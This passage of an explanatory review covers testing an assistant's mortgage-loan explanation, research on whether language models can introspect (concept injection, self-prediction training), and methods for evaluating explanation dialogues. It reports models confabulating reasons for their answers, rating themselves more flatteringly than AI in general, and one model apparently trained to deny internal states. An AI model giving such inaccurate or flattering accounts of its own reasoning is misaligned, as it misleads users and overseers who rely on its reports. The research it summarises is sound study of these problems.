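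The questions probably matter too. Every employee in Mayne and colleagues' data has a salary, a job level and a length of service, so an explanation of which counted most applies directly to the next employee. A changed general-knowledge question often depends on a fact missing from the explanation, so the observer has to guess what the model has learned. GPT-4 is also older than the models in the other study, but that may matter less, since a model as small as Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain there. The two studies could be compared properly if people made predictions on Mayne and colleagues' questions.

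### What prediction shows about faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness. Hong and Roth make no such claim, and say that an explanation can help people predict a model without being a faithful account of its decision. The addition example supports their caution. Someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. (The measured gain would be zero, because the observer can add without any help.)

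Prediction tests also can't expose a false explanation if the real cause and the stated one lead to the same answer in every test. If a model always favours shorter loans and its explanation is "it saves interest", the explanation will predict its advice perfectly until someone asks about a short loan that costs more. A low gain doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, because the observer may have misapplied it or the model's answers may vary between attempts. Qwen 3 32B had a normalized gain of 36%, but because its answers varied, even a perfect predictor could have reached only 78%.

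A positive gain shows that explanations contain usable information about how a model's answers change. But the gain is an average over many questions, so anyone who relies on a particular explanation needs to test it.

### Testing the mortgage explanation with "what if" questions

The assistant says it recommended the 15-year loan because it saves interest. If that is right, it should stop recommending the loan when the saving disappears. If the 15-year loan had a rate of 11% while the 30-year loan stayed at 5%, the shorter loan would cost about 209,200 in interest, 22,700 more than the longer one. The rate is unrealistic, but it tests whether the recommendation depends on the stated reason or on a general preference for short loans.

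A better way for the person to check the explanation is to open a new chat with the memory switched off and ask the original question with only the 15-year rate changed, to 11%, without mentioning the earlier advice. If they asked in the same chat, "What would you recommend if the 15-year rate were 11%?", the reply would only be the model's prediction about itself, and the model could fit it to the explanation it had just given. Since answers vary, the person should ask both the changed and the original question several times, each time in a new chat, and compare the answers. The results below are invented.

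| Question in ten new chats | Expected from the explanation | Chats recommending the 15-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 15-year loan | 9 |
| 15-year rate raised to 11% | 30-year loan | 1 |
| "I can pay at most 1,200 a month" | 30-year loan | 0 |
| "Which should I take?", without asking which is cheaper | 15-year loan | 3 |

The second row supports the explanation and is evidence against a fixed preference for short loans. The third fits what the assistant said in turn 8, that its advice depended on the person's income. The last row shows a cause that the explanation left out. When the word "cheaper" is removed, the assistant mostly stops recommending the 15-year loan, even though the saving in interest is the same. A drop from nine in ten to three in ten would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The advice therefore depended on the assistant's guess that "cheaper"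 meant total cost, which the person never confirmed.

Few people will open 40 chats before choosing a loan, although a product could run such tests automatically. Someone with time to test only one detail should change the one they are least sure about, such as how much they can afford each month, and check whether the recommendation stays the same in two or three new chats.

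## What a model can know about its own reasoning

In the invented test with forty new chats, the assistant mostly stopped recommending the 15-year loan when the word "cheaper" was removed. Its explanation in turn 8 hadn't mentioned that word. The assistant may have had no information about this cause, or it may have had some that didn't appear in the explanation.

### Four sources of an accurate self-report

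When a model describes itself correctly, the description can come from four places.

| Source | Example from the mortgage conversation | Who else could say it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text about models | "Assistants like me tend to give cautious advice." | Any model trained on similar text |
| The model's own visible output | "I recommended the loan with the lower total, so I was probably comparing totals." | Anyone who reads the conversation |
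| Learned knowledge of its own tendencies | "I usually favour shorter loans." | Someone who has tested this model many times |
| Current internal states | "The word 'cheaper' is pushing me towards total cost." | Nobody, without tools that read activations |

A model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. A correct statement about itself doesn't prove that it has this access, because the first two sources can also produce correct statements.

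According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, after writing a sentence. Other researchers then asked for a "crazy" sentence, and the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. It seems to have judged by the style of the sentence, as any reader could.

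General knowledge about models also explains a lot. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or lie under pressure. They also asked about "capable AI agents in general", then measured what each model did. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the behaviour (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

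| What the model saw | Question about itself | Question about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage in predicting its behaviour. When models could see the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. Models also described themselves flatteringly. For behaviours where a high rate was harmful, they estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below that of AI in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pushback, on any subject.

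On several of these tests the models behaved quite differently from one another, so each had tendencies of its own to know about. But the questions were about future behaviour, and a model might still have information about an answer it has just given.

### People also invent reasons

Psychologists found a similar problem in people. In *Telling more than we can know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

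Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour from general beliefs about why people do things, so an onlooker with the same beliefs would give the same explanation. Psychologists call a sincere but invented account a confabulation. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models similarly explain their own behaviour from general beliefs about AI.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which people described their own decisions accurately. Researchers can go further in testing a model's self-reports than a person's, because they can change the model's internal state directly and see whether the report changes.

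### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study first published in 2025, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description would change if the internal state changed. A model that has learned to call itself a "transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it hasn't inspected anything.
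- Internality: the state influences the report inside the network, and the model isn't just reading what it has already written.
- Internal recognition, which Lindsey calls metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The sentence is true, but nothing in the model need have recognised the thought before the word came out.

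A weaker definition of introspection requires the first three criteria, and a stricter one requires all four.

The main experiment works as follows:

1. Choose a word, such as "dust". Record the model's activations as it is about to answer "Tell me about dust", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
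3. While the model processes this question and writes its reply, add the numbers to its activations at one layer (one of the network's successive processing steps).
4. Ask the same question without injecting anything, to count false alarms.
5. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought and names the right concept, and if the report comes before the word itself. Otherwise the model could have noticed "dust" in its own text.

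Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Injecting concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often, which is evidence against a general bias towards "yes".

At these rates, a "yes" is informative, but a "no" is very weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of the trials, and the model answers "no" whenever it fails to detect the concept. A "no" then lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%, or 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5). In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

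Even a successful report may be partly invented. Lindsey could verify that the model had noticed the injection and named the concept, but could not verify its remarks that the thought felt "overly intense" or out of place.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the question "Why did you say that?" The researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model called the word an accident. When the researchers had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. So the model seems to use its earlier internal state to judge whether an answer was its own, but the reason it gives for the answer can still be a confabulation.

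### Noticing something unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't establish introspection in the stricter sense. For that, they say, the test must require privileged access, so that nobody can pass it using the input alone. The report must also come from second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeds a threshold, which could be very accurate without monitoring anything as a state of its own.

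Some earlier tests fail the first condition. In one, researchers measured which of two conflicting claims was stronger inside a model, for example that the capital of France is Paris or Rome. They sorted the results into three groups, and the model had to predict the group after seeing some examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true claim and 54% for the false one. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing from the model's later processing. It was right 50% and 55% of the time, respectively.

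In another test, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. For one kind of label, a classifier that saw only the input again did at least as well as the models. For another kind, when the researchers removed the link between labels and meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

Concept injection meets the first condition because it changes the activations but not the text. But in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials without injection, using only the prompt to make the model's state unusual, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" a given concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in none of the normal trials, 11% of the injection trials and about 48% of the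 prompt-only trials.

That version offered no way to answer "it was the prompt". Another version did. Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers with one of the two wordings that the researchers tried:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Changed only the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

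The model often detected an injection but gave the wrong cause almost as often as the right one. When it reported anything unusual, it attributed this to an injected thought 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a prompt. It therefore distinguished the two causes to some extent, but the difference was small and the results varied a lot between concepts.

Singh and colleagues tested open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and alter, because outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude. Their results therefore don't show how Claude would have done with the added condition. They also got their best results for Llama 3.1 70B by injecting at a very early layer, while Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers. An early injection may be more like a change in the text, which would make the two harder to tell apart.

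Other work supports the idea that models mostly notice that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer for each task, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its usable replies but named the right concept in only 14%. Three quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

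Locating a change may need even less self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. A fully pretrained model, OLMo 3 32B, was right 90% of the time when the change was made at the first layer, but only 38% when it was made a few layers later. A simple classifier could identify the altered sentence from an untrained network's activations 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Since the network's structure alone carries this information, a correct answer doesn't show that the model can inspect its reasoning in general.

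The strongest reply to the sceptics comes from tracing the model's internal processing. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that one set of features responds to injections and switches off another set that normally produces the answer "no". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applied Lindsey's four criteria and concluded that models process information about their internal state before they answer. The mechanism is therefore more than a simple bias towards "yes". Researchers still dispute whether it represents the state as the model's own, as the stricter definition requires.

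### Training models to report on themselves

Lindsey recounts that early work of this kind trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) later trained models to predict their own behaviour, for example whether their continuation of a number sequence would be odd or even. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3 70B's predictions about itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions about it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. The method failed on longer outputs, such as stories.

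This is evidence for privileged access, and so for the weaker definition. But similar models also predict each other well, and a model is most similar to itself, so similarity could explain the result. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controlled for similarity in a different task, judging sentences, and found no special self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues' result also doesn't meet the stricter definition, because a model could silently work out its answer and then check whether it is odd or even.

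Plunkett and colleagues asked models about the reasons behind their choices. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without stating the weights. Then, in separate chats, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
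|---|---|---|
| Models that had never seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training also helped with preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and they had no earlier choices to read in the conversation. This meets the weaker definition if the observer sees only one conversation, though someone who collected many of the model's choices could estimate the weights, as the researchers did. It may not meet the stricter definition, because training may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", which the model later looked up without monitoring any decision.

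A model can also act on a preference before it can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). Partway through training, the model's choices already matched the target weights closely (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Models that reported accurately also used more similar internal components for choosing and for reporting. This supports grounding, but all the models had learned simple, artificial preferences.

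A self-description can go out of date when a model changes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" The target answers described an earlier version of the model. The training also kept the model's behaviour close to that version, though it still shifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour in 63–82% of cases, depending on the task. When the training did not restrain the model's behaviour, its explanations fitted the old version better.

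Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. In one of the tasks, they also found that internal changes that altered the model's answer tended to alter its explanation in the same direction, so the two seem to share some computation. This supports the weaker definition for one kind of question. The researchers do not claim that the model is aware of its own processing. The mortgage customer needs an answer to the same question they asked about the hint, but about "cheaper" instead.

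### When a model can't report and when it won't

When a model doesn't report something about its own computation, the information may never reach the model's words, or training may have taught the model to deny having it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found the first pattern in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of each model's computation while it worked on an ordinary test question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The models' answers didn't distinguish these trials from unaltered control trials better than chance.

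In two of the models, however, the activations did contain information about the change, since a simple classifier could detect it from them with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model that Ferrara had trained for the task correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials. The untrained models therefore failed even the weaker definition, while the trained one met it for this one kind of event. One untrained model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after a real change. Given one altered and one unaltered trial at random, comparing its stated confidence would correctly identify the altered one about 65% of the time. The concept injection studies suggest that larger models may do better.

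In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. The model could be trained to name this state perfectly, but without that training it rarely reported the state more often than in matched control trials.

Macar and colleagues found signs that Gemma 3 27B had learned in training to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, the model detected 64% of injected concepts instead of 11%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. This denial seems to explain much of its earlier failure to report injections. The model still named the right concept in only 24% of trials, so removing the pattern didn't give it full access to its internal states.

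Denial doesn't explain every failure. Blandfort and Pawar also asked models only how many items on a list applied to them, so a model could admit to something without identifying it. This method revealed nothing that direct questions had missed. If the models had been hiding accurate self-knowledge, some of it should have shown up in the counts.

An ordinary user can't tell whether a model is unable to report an influence on its answer or is denying it. Either way, "I'm not aware of any other influence" is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

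### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on how their models should describe themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, asks models to be forthright about their knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, and not to claim confidently that they have or lack subjective experience. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be open about its confidence and reasoning, and that the reasoning it writes before an answer should reflect what really drives its behaviour. Anthropic doesn't treat Claude's statements about its own consciousness as evidence, because the training text could have produced them.

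Both documents call for honesty, but OpenAI's emphasizes what a model did and Anthropic's how it reasoned. OpenAI's request is fairly easy to enforce because people can often check a model's actions against a log. Anthropic's is more ambitious, since sincerity alone can't make a model's written reasoning match the real causes of its behavior. The shoppers in the stockings study weren't lying when they gave mistaken reasons for their choices. A rule against deception doesn't prevent this kind of confabulation, so a model also has to word its self-explanations to show what they are based on.

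### Separating record, inference and guess

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Two easy answers to the mortgage customer's "why" each ignore half of that conclusion.

A model asked to explain its advice may tell a confident story: "I weighed the interest you'd save against your monthly budget and decided that the saving mattered more." This sounds responsible, but the person never mentioned a budget, and they might now believe that the assistant has checked whether they can afford 1,582 a month. Sounding self-critical doesn't make such a story more reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models misjudged the ages of writers and then explained their mistakes. The model that described its bias most fluently was the most biased.

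The second is a blanket denial, such as "I'm an AI, so I can't know why I said anything." Despite its modest tone, this is a confident claim about the model, and the training experiments are evidence against it. It also leaves out useful facts. For example, the assistant can report without introspection that it didn't know the person's income, because the conversation shows this.

A better reply separates what the assistant can show from what it has worked out and what it is only guessing.

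| Kind of statement | What it rests on | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The conversation, tool logs and any visible reasoning | "You asked which loan was cheaper, and I recommended the one with less total interest. You hadn't told me your income." |
| Inference | A conclusion that anyone could draw from the record | "I seem to have taken 'cheaper' to mean total cost, because the loan I recommended has the higher monthly payment." |
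| Guess | General knowledge about models | "Chat assistants may also lean towards shorter loans if much of the advice they learned from does. I can't tell whether that affected my answer." |

The guess is deliberately about chat assistants in general, because questions in that form produced predictions that were at least as accurate and less flattering in Blandfort and Pawar's study. The assistant should also avoid phrases such as "I weighed" or "I considered" unless the visible reasoning contains that step. Even then, the step may not have determined the answer.

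Nobody has tested this wording on people, and not every "why" needs all three kinds of statement. Someone who only wants to choose a loan could get one sentence: "I went by total interest, and I don't know whether you can afford the higher payments." The longer version is useful when the person suspects a hidden influence, because it shows them what to test. If they then ask the original question in ten new chats without the word "cheaper" and share the results, the assistant could write, "Without that word, only three of the ten chats recommended the 15-year loan, so your wording probably did affect my advice."

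## Measuring whether the dialogue worked

After the mortgage conversation, the person might give the assistant five stars, say they now understand loans, or correctly work out what another loan would cost. Any of these can happen without the others, so evaluators should first decide what the dialogue was meant to achieve.

### Choosing measures from the purpose

| What the dialogue is for | What to measure | Example |
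|---|---|---|
| Giving true information | Correctness of content | Recalculate every figure the assistant gave |
| Knowing why | Comprehension | "Why does the 30-year loan cost more than twice the interest?" |
| Being able to act | Enabledness | Work out the interest on another bank's offer, without the assistant |
| Coping with new problems | Transfer | Explain why it is expensive to pay only the minimum on a credit card |
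| Remembering | Retention | Answer similar questions a week later |
| Knowing when to trust the assistant | Calibrated reliance | Accept or reject six of its answers, two of them wrong |
| Saving work | Effort | Minutes spent, and a rating of mental effort |
| Being pleasant to use | Satisfaction | "Would you use it again?" |

Few dialogues need all eight. Someone who will sign a contract next week mainly needs to compare offers and know which of the assistant's figures to check. In one of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a health app warns Margaret, who is 72, about a pattern she should discuss with her doctor. When she asks why, it lists accurate clinical readings. She finds them confusing and never mentions the warning at her appointment. The explanation would pass a test of accuracy, but it failed to get her to talk to her doctor about the pattern, which was its purpose.

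Researchers measure how well a model teaches far more often than whether people learn from it. Of the 88 studies that *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* examined, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, ten measured learning, and one of those ten tested transfer or delayed retention. Many of the 88 never set out to show learning, but even among the 34 that reported some result for the learner or the task, only ten measured it.

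A test of learning should be done without the assistant, because how well people do with its help is a poor measure of what they have learned. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths results from before and after ChatGPT's release. On word problems, which chatbots can easily solve, students appeared to do better in unsupervised work but did worse in supervised tests. The study compared years rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have contributed.

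### Feeling that one understands

People often think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that Chromik and colleagues found a similar result for AI. People felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. According to *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), even a scientifically correct video can lead learners to overestimate what they know.

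People's ratings of their own understanding can favor a chatbot whose users write worse explanations. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to a standard chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think. After using the standard chatbot to learn about a concept, people rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but their written explanations earned an average of 1.90 out of 3. People who used a version built around explanations from a "future self" rated their understanding lower (4.32) but earned higher grades (2.36).

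Grades on this task didn't differ significantly across the four groups, so they don't establish that the standard chatbot taught less. The second task, a logic puzzle, gives stronger evidence. People with the standard chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4, and those whose chatbot gave guided hints scored about 45% higher without reporting a heavier workload. The degree of overconfidence is harder to judge, because 4.65 on a rating scale isn't a prediction of a grade.

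Self-assessments can also miss real learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI during a study session raised students' test scores but not their assessment of their own knowledge. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Some of the benefit remained a week later. Students with access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the immediate result.

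Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people stop using an explainer they dislike. It just needs its own column in the results.

### When no two participants get the same explanation

Researchers testing an explanation dialogue can't hold the explanation constant while they vary the person, as they can with a leaflet, because the person's replies help produce the explanation. In a trial of the mortgage assistant, one person objects that the interest should only double, another asks about fees, and each gets a different explanation. Kim and colleagues, who proposed agentic interpretability, call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop".

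Explanation dialogues vary with both the person and the model, which makes a study hard to repeat and the effect of any one feature hard to isolate. Even experts who trained together and work on the same project may prefer different kinds of explanation, and a small change in someone's wording can lead to a substantially different reply from the model.

Kim and colleagues propose measuring what people can do after the conversation, since nobody can observe their mental models directly. If the aim was to improve a model, researchers can check whether it improved. If the aim was to learn how the model behaves, they can ask people to predict its behaviour in new cases. Where no correct answer is available, as with a chess idea that no human yet knows, they can check whether the player's rating rises. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model might improve for reasons unrelated to anyone's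 understanding.

They also suggest using language models in place of people for quick, cheap tests during development, and ending each conversation with a written summary, like meeting minutes, that others can check and discuss. But the summary could state that the person understood a point when they had only said "I see", much as the personal assistants described earlier recorded unaccepted proposals as facts.

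Random assignment solves more of the problem than this list suggests. A randomized dialogue trial can compare two ways of responding even if no two conversations match, just as a medical trial can compare two treatments even if doctors adjust every patient's dose. The dialogue trial can't show which turn made the difference. To test one kind of turn, such as a question that checks understanding, the software could decide at random whether to include it each time an opportunity arises.

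Raters who see only single replies can't replace such a trial. Mathur and Desai point out that an explanation affects people differently after a frustrating exchange than on its own.

### Model judges, rubrics and readability scores

Language models can grade thousands of replies cheaply. Cho and colleagues compared a model's scores with those of eight people with experience tutoring maths. The correlation was 0.87 for how caring a reply seemed but only 0.62 for how useful it was. Usefulness is closer to learning than caring is, and even perfect agreement would only show that the model can reproduce the tutors' opinions.

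High agreement with human labels can also be misleading. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a model judged whether a chat system's answers matched the information it had retrieved, and it agreed with the human labels about 90% of the time. But the humans had labelled 92–94% of the answers as matching, so a judge that always approved would have agreed at least as often without finding any errors. Researchers should report how many of the bad answers a judge catches and how many of the good ones it rejects.

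A language model can still struggle to tell good explanations apart when it scores them with a rubric, which lists criteria and points. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a model used two rubrics to compare learning activities from different AI systems. It gave nearly full marks to all of them on several criteria, and the largest gap between systems was under 7% of the scale. Expert teachers' comments distinguished the activities better. A model with a rubric can screen out obvious failures, but it may be unable to rank good explanations.

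Readability formulas measure even less. Flesch–Kincaid uses only the length of words and sentences, so it rates the false sentence "Twice the years means twice the interest" as easier (about US second-grade level) than "The interest more than doubles because the debt shrinks more slowly" (about sixth grade). *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) measured comprehension more directly by having learners highlight, after each of the model's turns, the words they hadn't understood. This finds unfamiliar words but misses those that people wrongly think they know.

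### Simulated learners

A language model can also play the learner, so researchers can test an explainer without recruiting anyone. This works only if the simulated learner responds to good and bad explanations as a person would.

In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had seven models play a student who had made a mistake in maths. The student then got feedback on the misconception behind the mistake, got feedback on a different misconception, or was told only that the answer was wrong. The table shows how often three of the models switched to the correct answer on arithmetic problems.

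| Model playing the student | Fitting feedback | Feedback on a different misconception | "That's wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% |

Do and colleagues calculate a "selective flip score" by subtracting the average of the last two columns from the first. The score is 91 − 81 = 10 points for Llama 3.3 70B and close to zero for most of the models. A customer simulated by one of these models might drop the doubling rule after almost any objection, so a useless explanation would look nearly as good as a helpful one.

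The study included no real students, who may also find the right answer when told to try again. The models were given only the wrong answer, not the misconception behind it. But when they first wrote out reasoning for the wrong answer, several produced a convincing version of the misconception and still abandoned it after any feedback. Training on examples of the desired behaviour raised one small model's arithmetic score by 56 points. Those examples showed how the researchers expected students to react, and real students may react differently.

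Simulated learners can also know too much. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied conversations in which teachers practised with simulated primary-school children. The model played each child from a description of what the child knew and misunderstood. When it departed from this description, it most often showed knowledge or skills the child shouldn't have, which accounted for 37% to 67% of the departures, depending on the lesson. The researchers selected only conversations with at least one departure, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

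Xu and colleagues then retested cases in which the child had known too much. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat violated the child's description again in 62% of cases when it saw only the teacher's last question, and in 88% when it also saw the original conversation. Replaying the conversation that had produced the error may make a repeat more likely. When the model generated new versions of the child's earlier replies, the rate was 70%, so the effect of a longer conversation may be smaller than the difference between 62% and 88%.

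In Xu and colleagues' tests, more capable models generally followed the description more closely, whereas in Do and colleagues' tests the better problem-solvers were less selective. The instructions may explain the difference, since only Xu and colleagues told the models what the child misunderstood. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends setting this kind of explicit limit on what a simulated learner may know.

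*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee et al., 2026) makes the closest comparison with real learners. It gave models the beginning of real online maths tutoring sessions and asked for the pupil's next message. When the real pupil had made an error, models told only to act like a student made the same error 1–3% of the time. Small models trained on real sessions did so 5–8% of the time, and GPT-4.1 with a summary of how that pupil had behaved in that session did so 19% of the time. No method could score 100%, because pupils are partly unpredictable, but a simulator that rarely makes pupils' errors gives an explainer little practice in correcting them.

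In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 models simulating users used AI assistants for the same kinds of task. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more positive feedback and made the assistants look more successful than they were with people. Subtracting a fixed amount from the success rate wouldn't correct this, because the error can go in either direction. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that tests with simulated shoppers overestimated an assistant's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated shoppers were also less accurate stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

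Researchers need human participants to estimate how much people learn, but simulated learners are still useful for finding faults before a trial, such as an assistant repeating the same explanation three times.

### A trial of the mortgage explanation

Suppose a team wants to know whether people learn more about loan interest by talking to the assistant than by reading about it. The team randomly assigns people to two groups.

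| Stage | Dialogue group | Text group |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Test, version A | Test, version A |
| Learning, up to 15 minutes | Chat with the assistant | Read a text |
| Straight after | Rating of own understanding, then test, version B | The same |
| A week later | Test, version C, then six answers to check | The same |

The text has to contain everything the assistant is likely to explain, including why the doubling rule fails. Otherwise the dialogue could produce better results just because it provides more information. The team can run pilot conversations, list the points that come up and write a text that covers them. Another option is to give each reader the transcript of someone else's conversation. This matches the content more closely, but the transcript answers another person's questions, which may also reduce how much the reader learns.

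This comparison can't show how much either method adds beyond the effect of taking the tests. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for a graduate admissions exam, but had no group that practised without a tutor, so it couldn't measure what the AI tutor added to practice. To measure this, the team would need a third group that only takes the tests.

Many studies leave out the first test. *PatchLens* (2026) did so to save time and avoid drawing attention to the material, and Fichtel and colleagues did so to avoid biasing participants. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups, but researchers can't measure how much each person learned without a first test. Fichtel and colleagues note that measuring this would take two tests of equal difficulty. The mortgage team needs three such tests, and it should vary which version people take first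 so that higher scores on an easier version aren't mistaken for learning.

Participants rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%, which shows whether they can tell what they know from what they don't. They rate their overall understanding before the second test because trying to explain something can make people realize they understand it less well than they thought. Two graders score the written answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

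At the end, participants check six answers from the assistant, two of them wrong. One wrong answer gives the total interest on a 25-year loan as 141,200 instead of 150,800, an error that comes from assuming that interest grows in proportion to the years. Someone who still believes this will probably accept the wrong answer. The team should report separately how often people accept right and wrong answers, because someone who rejects everything will catch both errors. The planted errors come last because the team has to reveal them afterwards, and revealing them before the delayed test would teach people something.

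The results should also take account of what people knew at the start, because an average over everyone would hide differences between groups. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who could already solve a problem did very well with a summary of the model's reasoning. Those who were only somewhat familiar with it did best with arguments for and against the answer, and for them the summary was the least helpful explanation.

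The team should choose one main outcome in advance, such as the score on the delayed test. If it tested eight independent measures separately at the 5% level, it would have a 34% chance of at least one false positive even if the dialogue made no difference.

### How many people the trial needs

The number depends on how much scores vary, how small a difference matters and how much risk of missing it the team accepts. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 16 points out of 100, about the same as in Fichtel and colleagues' comprehension test, and the team cares about differences of 5 points or more. It wants an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the 5% significance level. The number of people per group is then:

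n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16² / 5² ≈ 161

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Even with 161 people in each group, one trial in five would miss a true difference of 5 points. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many people, about 643 per group.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest difference that an existing study could reliably detect. With 277 people split evenly, as in Fichtel and colleagues' study, that difference is 2.8 × 16 × √(2 / 138.5), or about 5.4 points.

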